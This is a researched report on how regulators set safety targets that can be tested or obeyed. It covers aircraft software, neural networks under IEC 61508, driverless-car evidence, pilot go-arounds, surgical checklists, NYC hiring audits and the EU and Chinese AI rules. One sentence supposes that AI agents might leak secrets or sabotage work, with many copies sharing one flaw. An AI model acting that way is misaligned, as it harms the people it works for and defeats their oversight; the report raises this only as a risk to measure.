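To see how long a test of it would take, suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is no higher than r has to make the test long enough that a system failing at rate r would survive it by luck with a probability of only 1 − C:

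e^(−rT) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so showing a failure rate r of one in a billion per hour takes a test time T of about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to 342 years. The world's commercial jets fly very roughly 60 million hours a year, so the test would take about 50 years even if every jet carried the system.

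This assumes that the system doesn't fail during the test. If it fails once, the tester needs about 4.7 billion hours for the same confidence. If engineers then correct the fault, they have a new program, and the correction may have introduced another fault.

### Shortcuts that did not work

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined the obvious ways to shorten the test. One was to measure how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on any given input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability that aircraft need. But each remaining bug causes a failure more rarely than the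 last, and on a system that handles ten inputs a second, the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, the program runs once a second, and the versions fail independently, two will fail together in roughly one hour out of 100 million. If their failures are correlated, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

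A moderate amount of testing also cannot show that the versions are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions were independent would calculate a failure rate several hundred times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by working out what an observer should believe about a program. An observer who knows only that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To expect a billion hours, the observer must either watch for a billion hours or be nearly convinced before the test begins that the program is that reliable. They considered possible sources of that conviction, such as a mathematical proof that the program matches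 its specification, but such a proof can't show that the specification matches the real world.

Butler and Finelli called the result "a terrible bind". Regulators could either lower the requirement until a test could confirm it or give up measuring whether software met it.

### Inspecting how engineers work

Aviation regulators kept their target failure rate but gave up on measuring whether software meets it. The industry's software standard, DO-178, sets no error rate for programs. Littlewood and Strigini quote a passage saying that its drafters looked for a way to estimate one and decided that existing methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes almost the same words from a later standard.

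DO-178 instead prescribes how to develop the software, with more demanding steps for programs whose failure would be worse. The FAA calls this development assurance and accepts it where a system is too complex to test exhaustively. At the strictest level, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and someone other than the programmer must verify much of the work.

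Engineers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program raises the spoilers on the wings after landing if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is compressed. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests can meet the requirement. With 20 conditions there are more than a million combinations, and as few as 21 tests might be enough.

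The standard is achievable because a manufacturer can do all of this and an auditor can check the records. But nobody has shown that a program developed this way fails less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini called such certification "insufficient" to show this. Even if all 20 programs developed with a method had succeeded, an observer with no other information should expect about a 1 in 22 chance that the next one would fall short. For most methods, nobody knew how many earlier programs had really succeeded.

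Officials knew they were certifying aircraft without this proof. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

An accident in 2008 showed how long a fault can stay hidden. A Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its sensor units had sent false readings in brief spikes, and the flight control computers could not handle spikes a particular interval apart. Australian investigators found that this had caused a pitch-down on only that one flight in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. Those hours are less than 1% of the hours in the test above.

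Butler and Finelli predicted that disasters would become more frequent without a major change in methods. But airline travel has become much safer since 1993, even though computers now control far more of each aircraft. The FAA considers the in-service safety record acceptable and partly credits the older rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The record is good evidence that the whole system works, including the pilots, the backups and the investigation of accidents, but it is weaker evidence for any one of the steps in DO-178, some of which are very expensive.

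Careful development also can't make up for a bad requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software that pushed the nose down did what its specification required. Boeing had designed it to rely on a single sensor and had misjudged how quickly pilots would respond. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to get clearer documentation of failures and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

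Some engineers think standards have given up too readily on measuring software reliability. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can measure it in at least some useful cases. Standards are unlikely to require a measurement that is practical only sometimes, so a developer who does only what they require may miss a chance to reduce risk.

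British nuclear regulators lowered the reliability target to a level that tests could measure. Under guidelines from the early 1990s, a plant's safety analysis could not assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The same formula gives a test of about 30,000 demands without a failure, which engineers can carry out. A plant that needed more protection had to add a separate safety system. Aircraft have fewer ways to add such protection, because their flight controls must keep working in the air, whereas a reactor can be shut down.

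### Neural networks under rules for ordinary software

Many industries, including manufacturing and chemicals, rely on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). At the highest, SIL 4, a system that works continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, which would take some 34,000 years to test. Like DO-178, the standard mostly prescribes methods, with tables that grade techniques for each level from "highly recommended" to "not recommended".

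The 2010 edition gave artificial intelligence a poor grade. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, took this to mean that the standard did not recommend AI above SIL 1, the lowest level. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) said AI had previously been "forbidden" in industries under the standard. Both probably read too much into the grade. The table row is headed "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it seems to cover only one use of AI. Developers could also still use a "not recommended" technique if they justified it to the assessor.

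The rest of the standard was a bigger obstacle for neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer has written. Two international standards bodies published Technical Report 5469 in 2024, and India adopted it as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report goes through the tables one technique at a time. Engineers are supposed to start with a precise safety requirement, but it is hard to specify everyone who counts as a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs. They can apply coding rules to the software that runs a network, but hardly to the network itself.

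Tests of the code's structure can even be misleading. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so its program contains few decisions. A handful of images might exercise every line of code, but engineers would learn almost nothing about how the network handles other images.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, concludes that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose inner workings engineers can't analyse. Statistical testing could in theory replace them, but safety engineers disagree about whether to accept it, and at the highest safety levels it would take thousands of years. A developer could neither follow the prescribed process nor measure the result. The standard came close to a de facto ban on critical uses of neural networks, although its drafters wrote most of it with ordinary software in mind.

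### What the newer standards allow

Technical Report 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how much of the existing method still works. The scope of the third edition of IEC 61508 now addresses AI, and voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). A draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, used the same three classes.

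| Class | Can engineers show that it is safe enough? | Treatment in the draft third edition |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing safety standards | Covered |
| II | Only with additional methods | Covered, if it also meets a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | No known method is sufficient | Not covered, although the standard can apply to the hardware it runs on |

The software libraries that a neural network runs on can be in Class I, but the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III. Whether a developer succeeds therefore depends heavily on whether an assessor accepts the additional methods as adequate. The specification meant to supply those methods was still in preparation this year. Its third part, which gives examples, was a committee draft when comments closed in April, according to ISO/IEC.

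Even a Class III network can work in a dangerous place if something else keeps people safe. Suppose a factory robot uses a neural network to decide how to pick up parts. A conventional light curtain cuts the power whenever a person comes too close, and the network can't override it. If the network makes a mistake, the factory loses some parts or some time. The 2024 report lets engineers use existing standards here, since the network plays no part in the safety function and can't affect it.

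Ladkin doubts that the report's description of AI is general enough. The report describes a model that stores knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that uses it, for instance to make a prediction. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter whose neural network adjusted the control commands in flight, partly to help pilots fly a damaged aircraft. Ladkin shows that this design doesn't fit the description, so it is unclear how the report's guidance would apply to it.

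Other industries are also adding rules for AI instead of excluding it. ISO (2024) published a specification on AI in road vehicles that builds on the car industry's main electronic safety standard, and ISO (2026) lists proposals for two new parts. The railway industry has been more cautious. A planned amendment to its software standard, described in iTeh's *Railway Applications*, would acknowledge that AI can be useful in areas not critical to safety.

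The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists pilots or works alongside them. It covers systems that finish learning before they enter service, so the version an assessor examines is the one that flies. It doesn't yet offer a way to approve a neural network that would fly an airliner without human supervision.

Most of these rules let a neural network advise a person or work behind a conventional guard. Neither arrangement suits a driverless car. A simple device can stop a robot when anything crosses a beam, but a car that braked for every nearby object could not get through a city. The car needs the neural network to recognise which objects it should brake for.

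### The miles needed to match human drivers

In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her, but as Ladkin recounts, the software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking system. Over the previous year and a half, Uber's 40 test vehicles had been in 37 incidents, many of them collisions.

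Carmakers have an advantage over aircraft manufacturers, which is that the drivers they hope to replace crash quite often. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND used the test-time formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as people. Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the cars would need to drive this far without a death:

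3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to complete this test. At 30 miles an hour, the human rate is one death in about 3 million hours, so the test is hundreds of times shorter than the one for aircraft.

Measuring the cars' death rate is also much harder than showing that it is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would require the fleet to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injury rates take less driving to test because injuries are more common. About 4 million miles without a reported injury would show that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers in that respect, though some injuries would be expected in any large fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving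 before selling them.

As a guide for approving fully automated vehicles, European Union rules from 2022 suggest a similar limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the formula, demonstrating this rate would take 30 million hours without a death. That is too long for a trial before launch, but a large commercial fleet could reach it within years.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has gathered much of its safety evidence while carrying passengers. In a 2025 study, its researchers compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal government. For human drivers, they used police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, counting only similar vehicles and roads. Police never hear about many minor injuries,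 so the researchers adjusted the human figures upward.

Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 96% fewer intersection crashes that caused any injury. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles, and the company reported about 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had.

Waymo did the study itself, which is a weakness, but outsiders can look up the crash reports, and insurance records support the result. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than would be expected from human drivers. The reduction was still 90% when compared with human drivers in recent car models with modern safety features. Claims usually depend on who was at fault, so this comparison doesn't count every crash that another driver caused.

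Other limits are harder to remove. The 56.7 million miles were on city streets, mostly in places with good weather, so they provide little evidence about safety on motorways or in snow. Waymo also changes its software regularly, so the total mixes several versions, and a new one could in principle be worse than the average of those before it.

There is much less evidence on deaths. At the rate RAND used, there would be about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles of human driving. Self-driving cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 25% chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. A simple count would include this crash in Waymo's total, although a human driver stopped in the same place could not have prevented it.

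Waymo has therefore nearly shown that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where it operates. It has not yet shown the same for deaths, although the injury result makes it likely, because fewer severe crashes should mean fewer deaths.

### Careful and competent drivers

The average human driver is a low standard for safety, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher one. It requires the government to write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles.

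The wording resembles Britain's law on careless driving, so courts have long experience applying it to particular mistakes. But nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. Police record who crashed but don't know how many miles careful drivers covered. Regulators could exclude crashes involving alcohol or speeding, but they would also have to exclude the miles people drove without crashing after drinking or while speeding, which nobody has measured.

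Waymo has tried to build such a driver in software. In 2022 its researchers simulated a small set of fatal crashes from Arizona and replaced one of the human drivers with a model of a person who is always alert and never looks away from the road. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's own system avoided 75%. This gives regulators a specific benchmark, but the result depends on how quickly the researchers assumed an alert person would react and which crashes they chose.

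A careful driver also obeys rules whose violation rarely shows up in crash figures. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo could have had an excellent injury rate that month and still failed the British test. A regulator applying the test would need to examine individual driving decisions as well as overall crash figures.

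### Where a human baseline helps

Comparison with people works best when a machine takes over a job that people already do imperfectly. Littlewood and Strigini gave robotic surgery as an example in 1993. Surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, and a hospital could find out within a reasonable time whether it did. The public already accepts the risk from human surgeons to some extent, so the regulator doesn't have to invent a limit.

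Aviation's target also began with a comparison, since British regulators started from the accident rate of existing aircraft. They limited all of Concorde's systems together to one severe accident in 10 million hours. Testing that would take 30 million hours, or about half a year of flying by the world's jets. The regulators then divided the limit by 100 to set one for each system, which made it untestable in practice. Self-driving cars are easier to judge partly because regulators can look at total harm and don't need a separate figure for each part of the car.

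The comparison can fail even for driving, because human drivers make their mistakes separately. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so one fault can affect all of them on the same day. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. An average over millions of ordinary miles does little to predict such an event, and the human record contains no equivalent.

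Some functions have no human performance to compare them with. Computers on modern airliners make constant small corrections and prevent manoeuvres that would overstress the aircraft, more quickly and reliably than pilots of older aircraft could. AI companies have the same difficulty with their most capable models. A company could compare how often its AI agents and its employees leak secrets or sabotage work, but unlike an employee, an agent can run as thousands of copies that share the same flaw. Some researchers have also proposed limits on the probability of human extinction, but there is no past rate to base them on.

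## Go-arounds, surgical checklists and hiring audits that people skip

Nobody can supply the proof that the target for aircraft software requires. Airlines also have a safety rule that their crews can follow but hardly ever do. Surgical teams and New York City employers have neglected easy rules too, and researchers have measured how often. When few people comply with a rule, it may be too strict, in which case regulators should relax it. That explanation fits the pilots fairly well. The other two rules required very little, and they failed because staff completed the steps without doing them properly or because nobody checked.

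### Landing from an unstable approach

Airlines require a crew to abandon an unstable approach, such as one that is too fast, too high or too steep. The crew adds power, climbs away and tries again, a manoeuvre called a go-around. Typical criteria limit the descent rate to 1,000 feet a minute and the speed to 10 to 20 knots above the reference speed for landing. There can be as many as eight criteria, and the aircraft must meet all of them by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather.

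Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, written for the Flight Safety Foundation, that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in 95% to 97% of these cases. In AeroSafety World's *Normalization of Deviance* (2015), Chris Sharber, an instructor at United Airlines, calculates that at similar rates, an airline with 1,800 flights a day would have about 54 unstable approaches a day, 52 of which would end in a landing.

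Nearly all such landings end safely. But about 65% of airline accidents happen during approach and landing, and Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent roughly half of all accidents, though they admit that the studies behind this estimate are somewhat subjective. Just over half of the landings that ran off a runway had followed a stable approach, so better compliance at 500 feet would not have prevented those.

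The Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots for the project to find out why crews land from an unstable approach instead of going around. Many had done both in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots one of the two events to describe, so differences in the answers should reflect the situation more than the type of pilot.

Pilots who described landing from an unstable approach rated the instability as much less risky or unmanageable than those who described a go-around, with averages of 2.36 and 4.20 on a six-point scale. Fewer than half of those who landed had discussed going around. Both groups were about equally tired, and neither thought company pressure had influenced them much. Those who landed often regretted it afterwards, but they also considered their company's criteria unrealistic.

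Pilots' personal limits were looser than the official ones. They generally thought an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent as late as 500 feet. They also worried much more about an unstable approach when braking conditions were poor, whereas a typical policy treats a long, dry runway the same as a short, wet one. The Foundation's earlier guidance had made 500 feet look arbitrary by letting pilots who circle before landing wait until 300 feet to level their wings.

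Full compliance would also create dangers. A short-haul pilot goes around only once or twice a year, and about one go-around report in ten describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Crews now go around on about 1 approach in 340 for all reasons, which would be about five go-arounds a day at Sharber's imaginary airline. If every unstable approach ended in a go-around, the airline would have about 57 a day. At the reported rate, five or six of those might turn hazardous, and many of the 57 would replace landings only slightly outside the criteria.

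The rule's strictness explains only part of the low compliance, because managers also barely enforced it. The project also surveyed 128 airline managers, and the 34 who estimated the industry's compliance rate put it at 20% on average, nearly seven times the true figure. Many airlines' monitoring software reported an approach only if it broke two or more criteria, although breaking one was enough to require a go-around. Fewer than half of the pilots who described an unstable landing said their company reprimanded crews for such landings. A couple of airlines told the researchers privately that their crews complied almost every time, so the existing rule was achievable.

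### Moving the limit to 300 feet

Blajev and Curtis proposed new criteria that they thought crews would follow. A crew on an unstable approach could continue past 1,000 or 500 feet if it could realistically meet the requirement for the next height, but it would have to go around immediately if the approach was still unstable at 300 feet. United had introduced a less radical version in 2010.

| Height above ground | Typical rule | United's rule from 2010 | Foundation's 2017 proposal |
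|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Go around if unstable in cloud | Announce the problem and correct it | Have wheels and flaps set for landing |
| 500 feet | Go around if unstable in any weather | Go around if unstable | Be stable, or able to be by 300 feet |
| 300 feet | Go around if unstable | Go around if unstable | Go around if unstable |

They chose 300 feet partly by considering an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute, about twice the normal rate, with its engines idling. US design rules require an airliner to be able to climb with the power available eight seconds after the pilot moves the throttles. If the aircraft kept descending at the full rate for all eight seconds, it would lose:

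1,500 / 60 × 8 = 200 feet

That leaves 100 feet to spare, and a real aircraft would lose less height because its descent would slow as the engines responded.

In *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues had airline pilots land in simulators from a variety of unstable positions, even when the pilots would have preferred to go around. Touchdowns differed little whether the pilots started at 500 or 300 feet, but the aircraft's state at 100 feet made a significant difference. Pilots can therefore correct many of the approaches that the current rule tells them to abandon. The results may somewhat overstate how well pilots would do on real flights, because they had no passengers or schedule to consider and began to anticipate the problems after a few runs.

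The same research casts doubt on whether pilots disobey mainly because they find the rule too strict. All but two of the 36 pilots in the first experiment were satisfied with their own airline's criteria. When 24 pilots later tried the new criteria, 10 found them unacceptable and half would have changed the 300-foot limit. Several thought it was too low or saw no good reason to lower it. Perhaps pilots approve of a strict rule in general but make exceptions for themselves when a particular approach looks manageable.

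If so, pilots could make exceptions to a looser rule too, but closer to the ground. Sharber compares unstable landings to the Challenger disaster. NASA had kept launching shuttles despite known leaks in the seals of their booster rockets, and after 24 successful flights the leaks had come to seem acceptable. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance. An airline that moves its limit to suit its pilots' habits might appear to endorse it, and pilots could conclude that the limit will move again if enough of them ignore it.

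Blajev and Curtis would answer that pilots are more likely to respect a limit at 300 feet because it marks a real increase in danger. They also want managers to set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. We could test their answer by measuring what share of crews go around when they are unstable at 300 feet. If that share stayed near 3%, strictness would not have been the main problem.

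United's unstable approaches fell by about 22% over four years, but Sharber said that compliance with the go-around rule had improved only "a little bit". The new procedure seems to have helped crews to stabilise the aircraft in time more than it persuaded them to give up a landing. This is only limited evidence, because there was no comparison group and other changes at the airline may have contributed. The Foundation's review committee wanted an operational trial before formally adopting the 2017 proposal, and Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* describes the study and development that followed from 2018 to 2020.

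### The surgical checklist in trials and in use

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist takes only a few minutes. The team goes through 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity, for example, and count the sponges and instruments.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a test of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The study compared about 3,700 operations before the hospitals introduced the checklist with about 4,000 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist.

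Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covers more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted the checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but not with the near-halving of deaths in the earlier study.

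The earlier study may have exaggerated the benefit because it had no comparison hospitals and the staff knew that researchers were watching. Ontario's teams reported using the checklist in well over 90% of operations, but they may also have used it less thoroughly than they reported. If proper use cuts deaths by 47%, as in the earlier study, and only one Ontario team in five used the checklist properly, deaths would fall by about 9% overall (0.47 × 0.2), close to the 8% that Urbach and colleagues observed. Deaths could also fall by that much if every team used the checklist properly but it had only a weak effect.

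A Norwegian trial is evidence that the checklist itself can help. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015), surgical departments adopted the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, although the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

Nobody filmed the Ontario operations, but researchers elsewhere have compared hospital records with what teams did. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* used video from 45 gynaecological operations in 2021. The teams began the first two stages of the checklist in every operation and the last in 80%, but they completed only 47% of the items. According to the patients' records, they completed 89%.

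Direct observers have found similar problems elsewhere. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports shortcomings in checklist use among 854 cases that trained observers recorded at ten hospitals, all of which said that they used checklists as standard practice. *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room* (Melekie and Getahun, 2015) reports that teams at an Ethiopian hospital did not use the checklist at all in most operations, and used it in only 39.7% of 282.

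Records can be inflated without planned deception like Volkswagen's. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* followed 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital that was legally required to document its compliance. The hospital based its reports on a separate compliance form, not on the checklist itself. Managers get good figures from such a system as long as nurses fill in the form, whatever the surgeons and anaesthetists do.

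Difficulty doesn't explain why clinicians skip items on the surgical checklist. In a 2011 survey by Haynes and colleagues, about 80% of clinicians at the hospitals in the original study said the checklist was easy to use, and 93% would want it used if they were having surgery themselves. About 20% thought it took too long, which may be a fair complaint given how many other procedures they have to follow.

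### How much effort people will spend on rules

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) proposed in *The Compliance Budget* that employees will put only limited effort into following rules for their employer's benefit. Once they reach that limit, they may not meet even a small extra demand. The idea came from interviews about computer security, which can't show how high the limit is or how quickly people reach it.

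Some hospitals provide better measurements because they record electronically whether staff clean their hands. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance* (Dai et al., 2015) covers 13.7 million occasions on which 4,157 caregivers at 35 hospitals should have cleaned their hands. Compliance fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points between the start and end of a typical 12-hour shift. It fell further when the work was more intense and recovered more after longer breaks between shifts.

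Compliance fell 8.7 points over the shift even though the rule stayed just as easy to follow, so a regulator can't judge whether people will follow a rule from the rule alone. A three-minute checklist may be too much for a team that already has dozens of other checks to complete. Hospitals could respond by removing less useful checks instead of shortening the checklist. But the 8.7-point decline is much too small to explain why teams skip half the items, so fatigue is probably only a minor cause.

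It explains even less about go-arounds. The pilots who landed were no more tired than those who went around, and both groups gave reluctance to take on the extra work a low rating. But airline crews often break procedures. Sharber cites observers' data showing that crews deliberately broke at least one procedure on 40% to 60% of flights, and gives reasons ranging from saving time to disliking a procedure.

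### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or recommends job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

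The main calculation is simple. If a tool recommends 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women for interview, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's "impact ratio" is 20/30, or 0.67. The auditor repeats this for each racial group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can legally publish a very poor result and keep using the tool. Employers can often share an audit that the software's vendor has arranged, which makes compliance even easier.

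Few employers published audit reports or notices. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

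These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. Some of the 391 may not have used hiring software at all, just as some AI companies that pledged to mark generated images made no image generators. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a person's judgement. An employer that considers both the score and an interview can conclude that the interview matters more, and doesn't have to explain this to anyone. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is illegal.

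Employers also have a reason to interpret the law this way. A common rule of thumb treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so rejected women could use the published ratio for the tool in the example as evidence in a discrimination claim. A $500 penalty is trivial compared with the cost of such a claim, so an employer that expects a bad result may be safer publishing nothing.

The city was unlikely to catch it. In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, concluded that the city department's enforcement of the law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, whereas the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144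 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list other failings, including that the department handled complaints inconsistently and opened few investigations on its own initiative.

Complaints were a poor basis for enforcement. According to a newsletter from the comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know when software has screened them, and the department had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing. So an employer that published a flawed audit was easier to catch than one that ignored the law completely.

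More audits would not necessarily make hiring fairer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to examine a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. With such broad discretion, some audits could do little more than satisfy the rules on paper.

The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, but better complaint handling will not determine which employers the law covers. The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software and to explain any exemption it claims. This would add a small burden but give inspectors a statement to check. Relaxing the law would do little, since it already lets employers use a tool with any level of measured bias.

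## AI laws rewritten so that they could be met

The first drafts of AI rules in the European Union and China were impossible to obey. The EU's 2021 draft required data sets to be free of errors and complete, and China's 2023 draft required AI output to be truthful. The EU and China both softened the wording before the rules took effect.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| EU: errors and gaps in data | "Free of errors and complete" | The same, but only "to the best extent possible" and for the intended purpose |
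| EU: who the data covers | "Representative" | "Sufficiently representative" |
| China: generated content | "True and accurate" | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| China: training data | Developer guarantees that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Effective measures to improve these qualities |
| China: preventing banned output from recurring | Retrain the model within three months | Act promptly, with no fixed deadline |

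### Data free of errors

The EU's AI Act applies many of its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test these systems. Under the European Commission's 2021 proposal, a company that broke this article could have faced a fine of up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for banned uses of AI.

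Large data sets nearly always contain errors. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in one part of ImageNet, a collection of pictures that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition systems. Sometimes experts don't agree on the correct label, for instance when two radiologists interpret a scan differently.

Even a company with a perfect data set could prove it was perfect only by checking every record. Suppose the company checks 3,000 random records out of a million and finds no errors. By the formula used for aircraft software, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 record in 1,000 is wrong, which still allows for almost 1,000 errors.

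Complete training data is even harder to achieve. Suppose a company trains a surgical robot on the records of 300,000 patients, and there are 1,000 anatomical variants that each occur in one person in 100,000. Each variant has about a 5% chance of being absent from the records, so about 50 of them will be missing. More records would fill some of these gaps, but nobody has a full list of human anatomical variants, so nobody can say how many would be enough.

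The Commission may not have meant the words literally. It referred in the proposal's preamble to data that was complete "in view of the intended purpose of the system", but left this qualification out of the rule. The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, includes the qualification and adds "to the best extent possible".

These additions leave a good deal to judgement. Suppose 2% of a company's scans have the wrong label, and a second radiologist could halve that for €2 million. The company could do this, but it is unclear whether the law would require it. Article 10 doesn't mention cost, so a literal reader could find it stricter than Britain's test of gross disproportion, while a lenient one could take "possible" to mean affordable. The preamble does make clear that the rule should not prevent developers from using techniques that protect privacy, some of which deliberately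 make data less exact.

Other parts of Article 10 are easier to check. A developer must examine its data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. It must also identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. An inspector can see whether the developer has done this work, even if nobody can say whether the data is as good as possible. For most stand-alone systems, the developer makes the first assessment itself.

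The EU probably gave up little protection by changing the text. Almost every developer would have violated the first version, and regulators would have had to choose which ones to punish.

### Duties that came before the standards

Companies were counting on technical standards to learn what Article 10 and similar rules meant in practice. If a company follows a European standard that the Commission has recognised, regulators must presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

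A company could still comply by making its own case, but it would have to guess what regulators would accept. Without any standards, some makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, would also need an outside assessor, because they could assess their own products only if they applied recognised standards.

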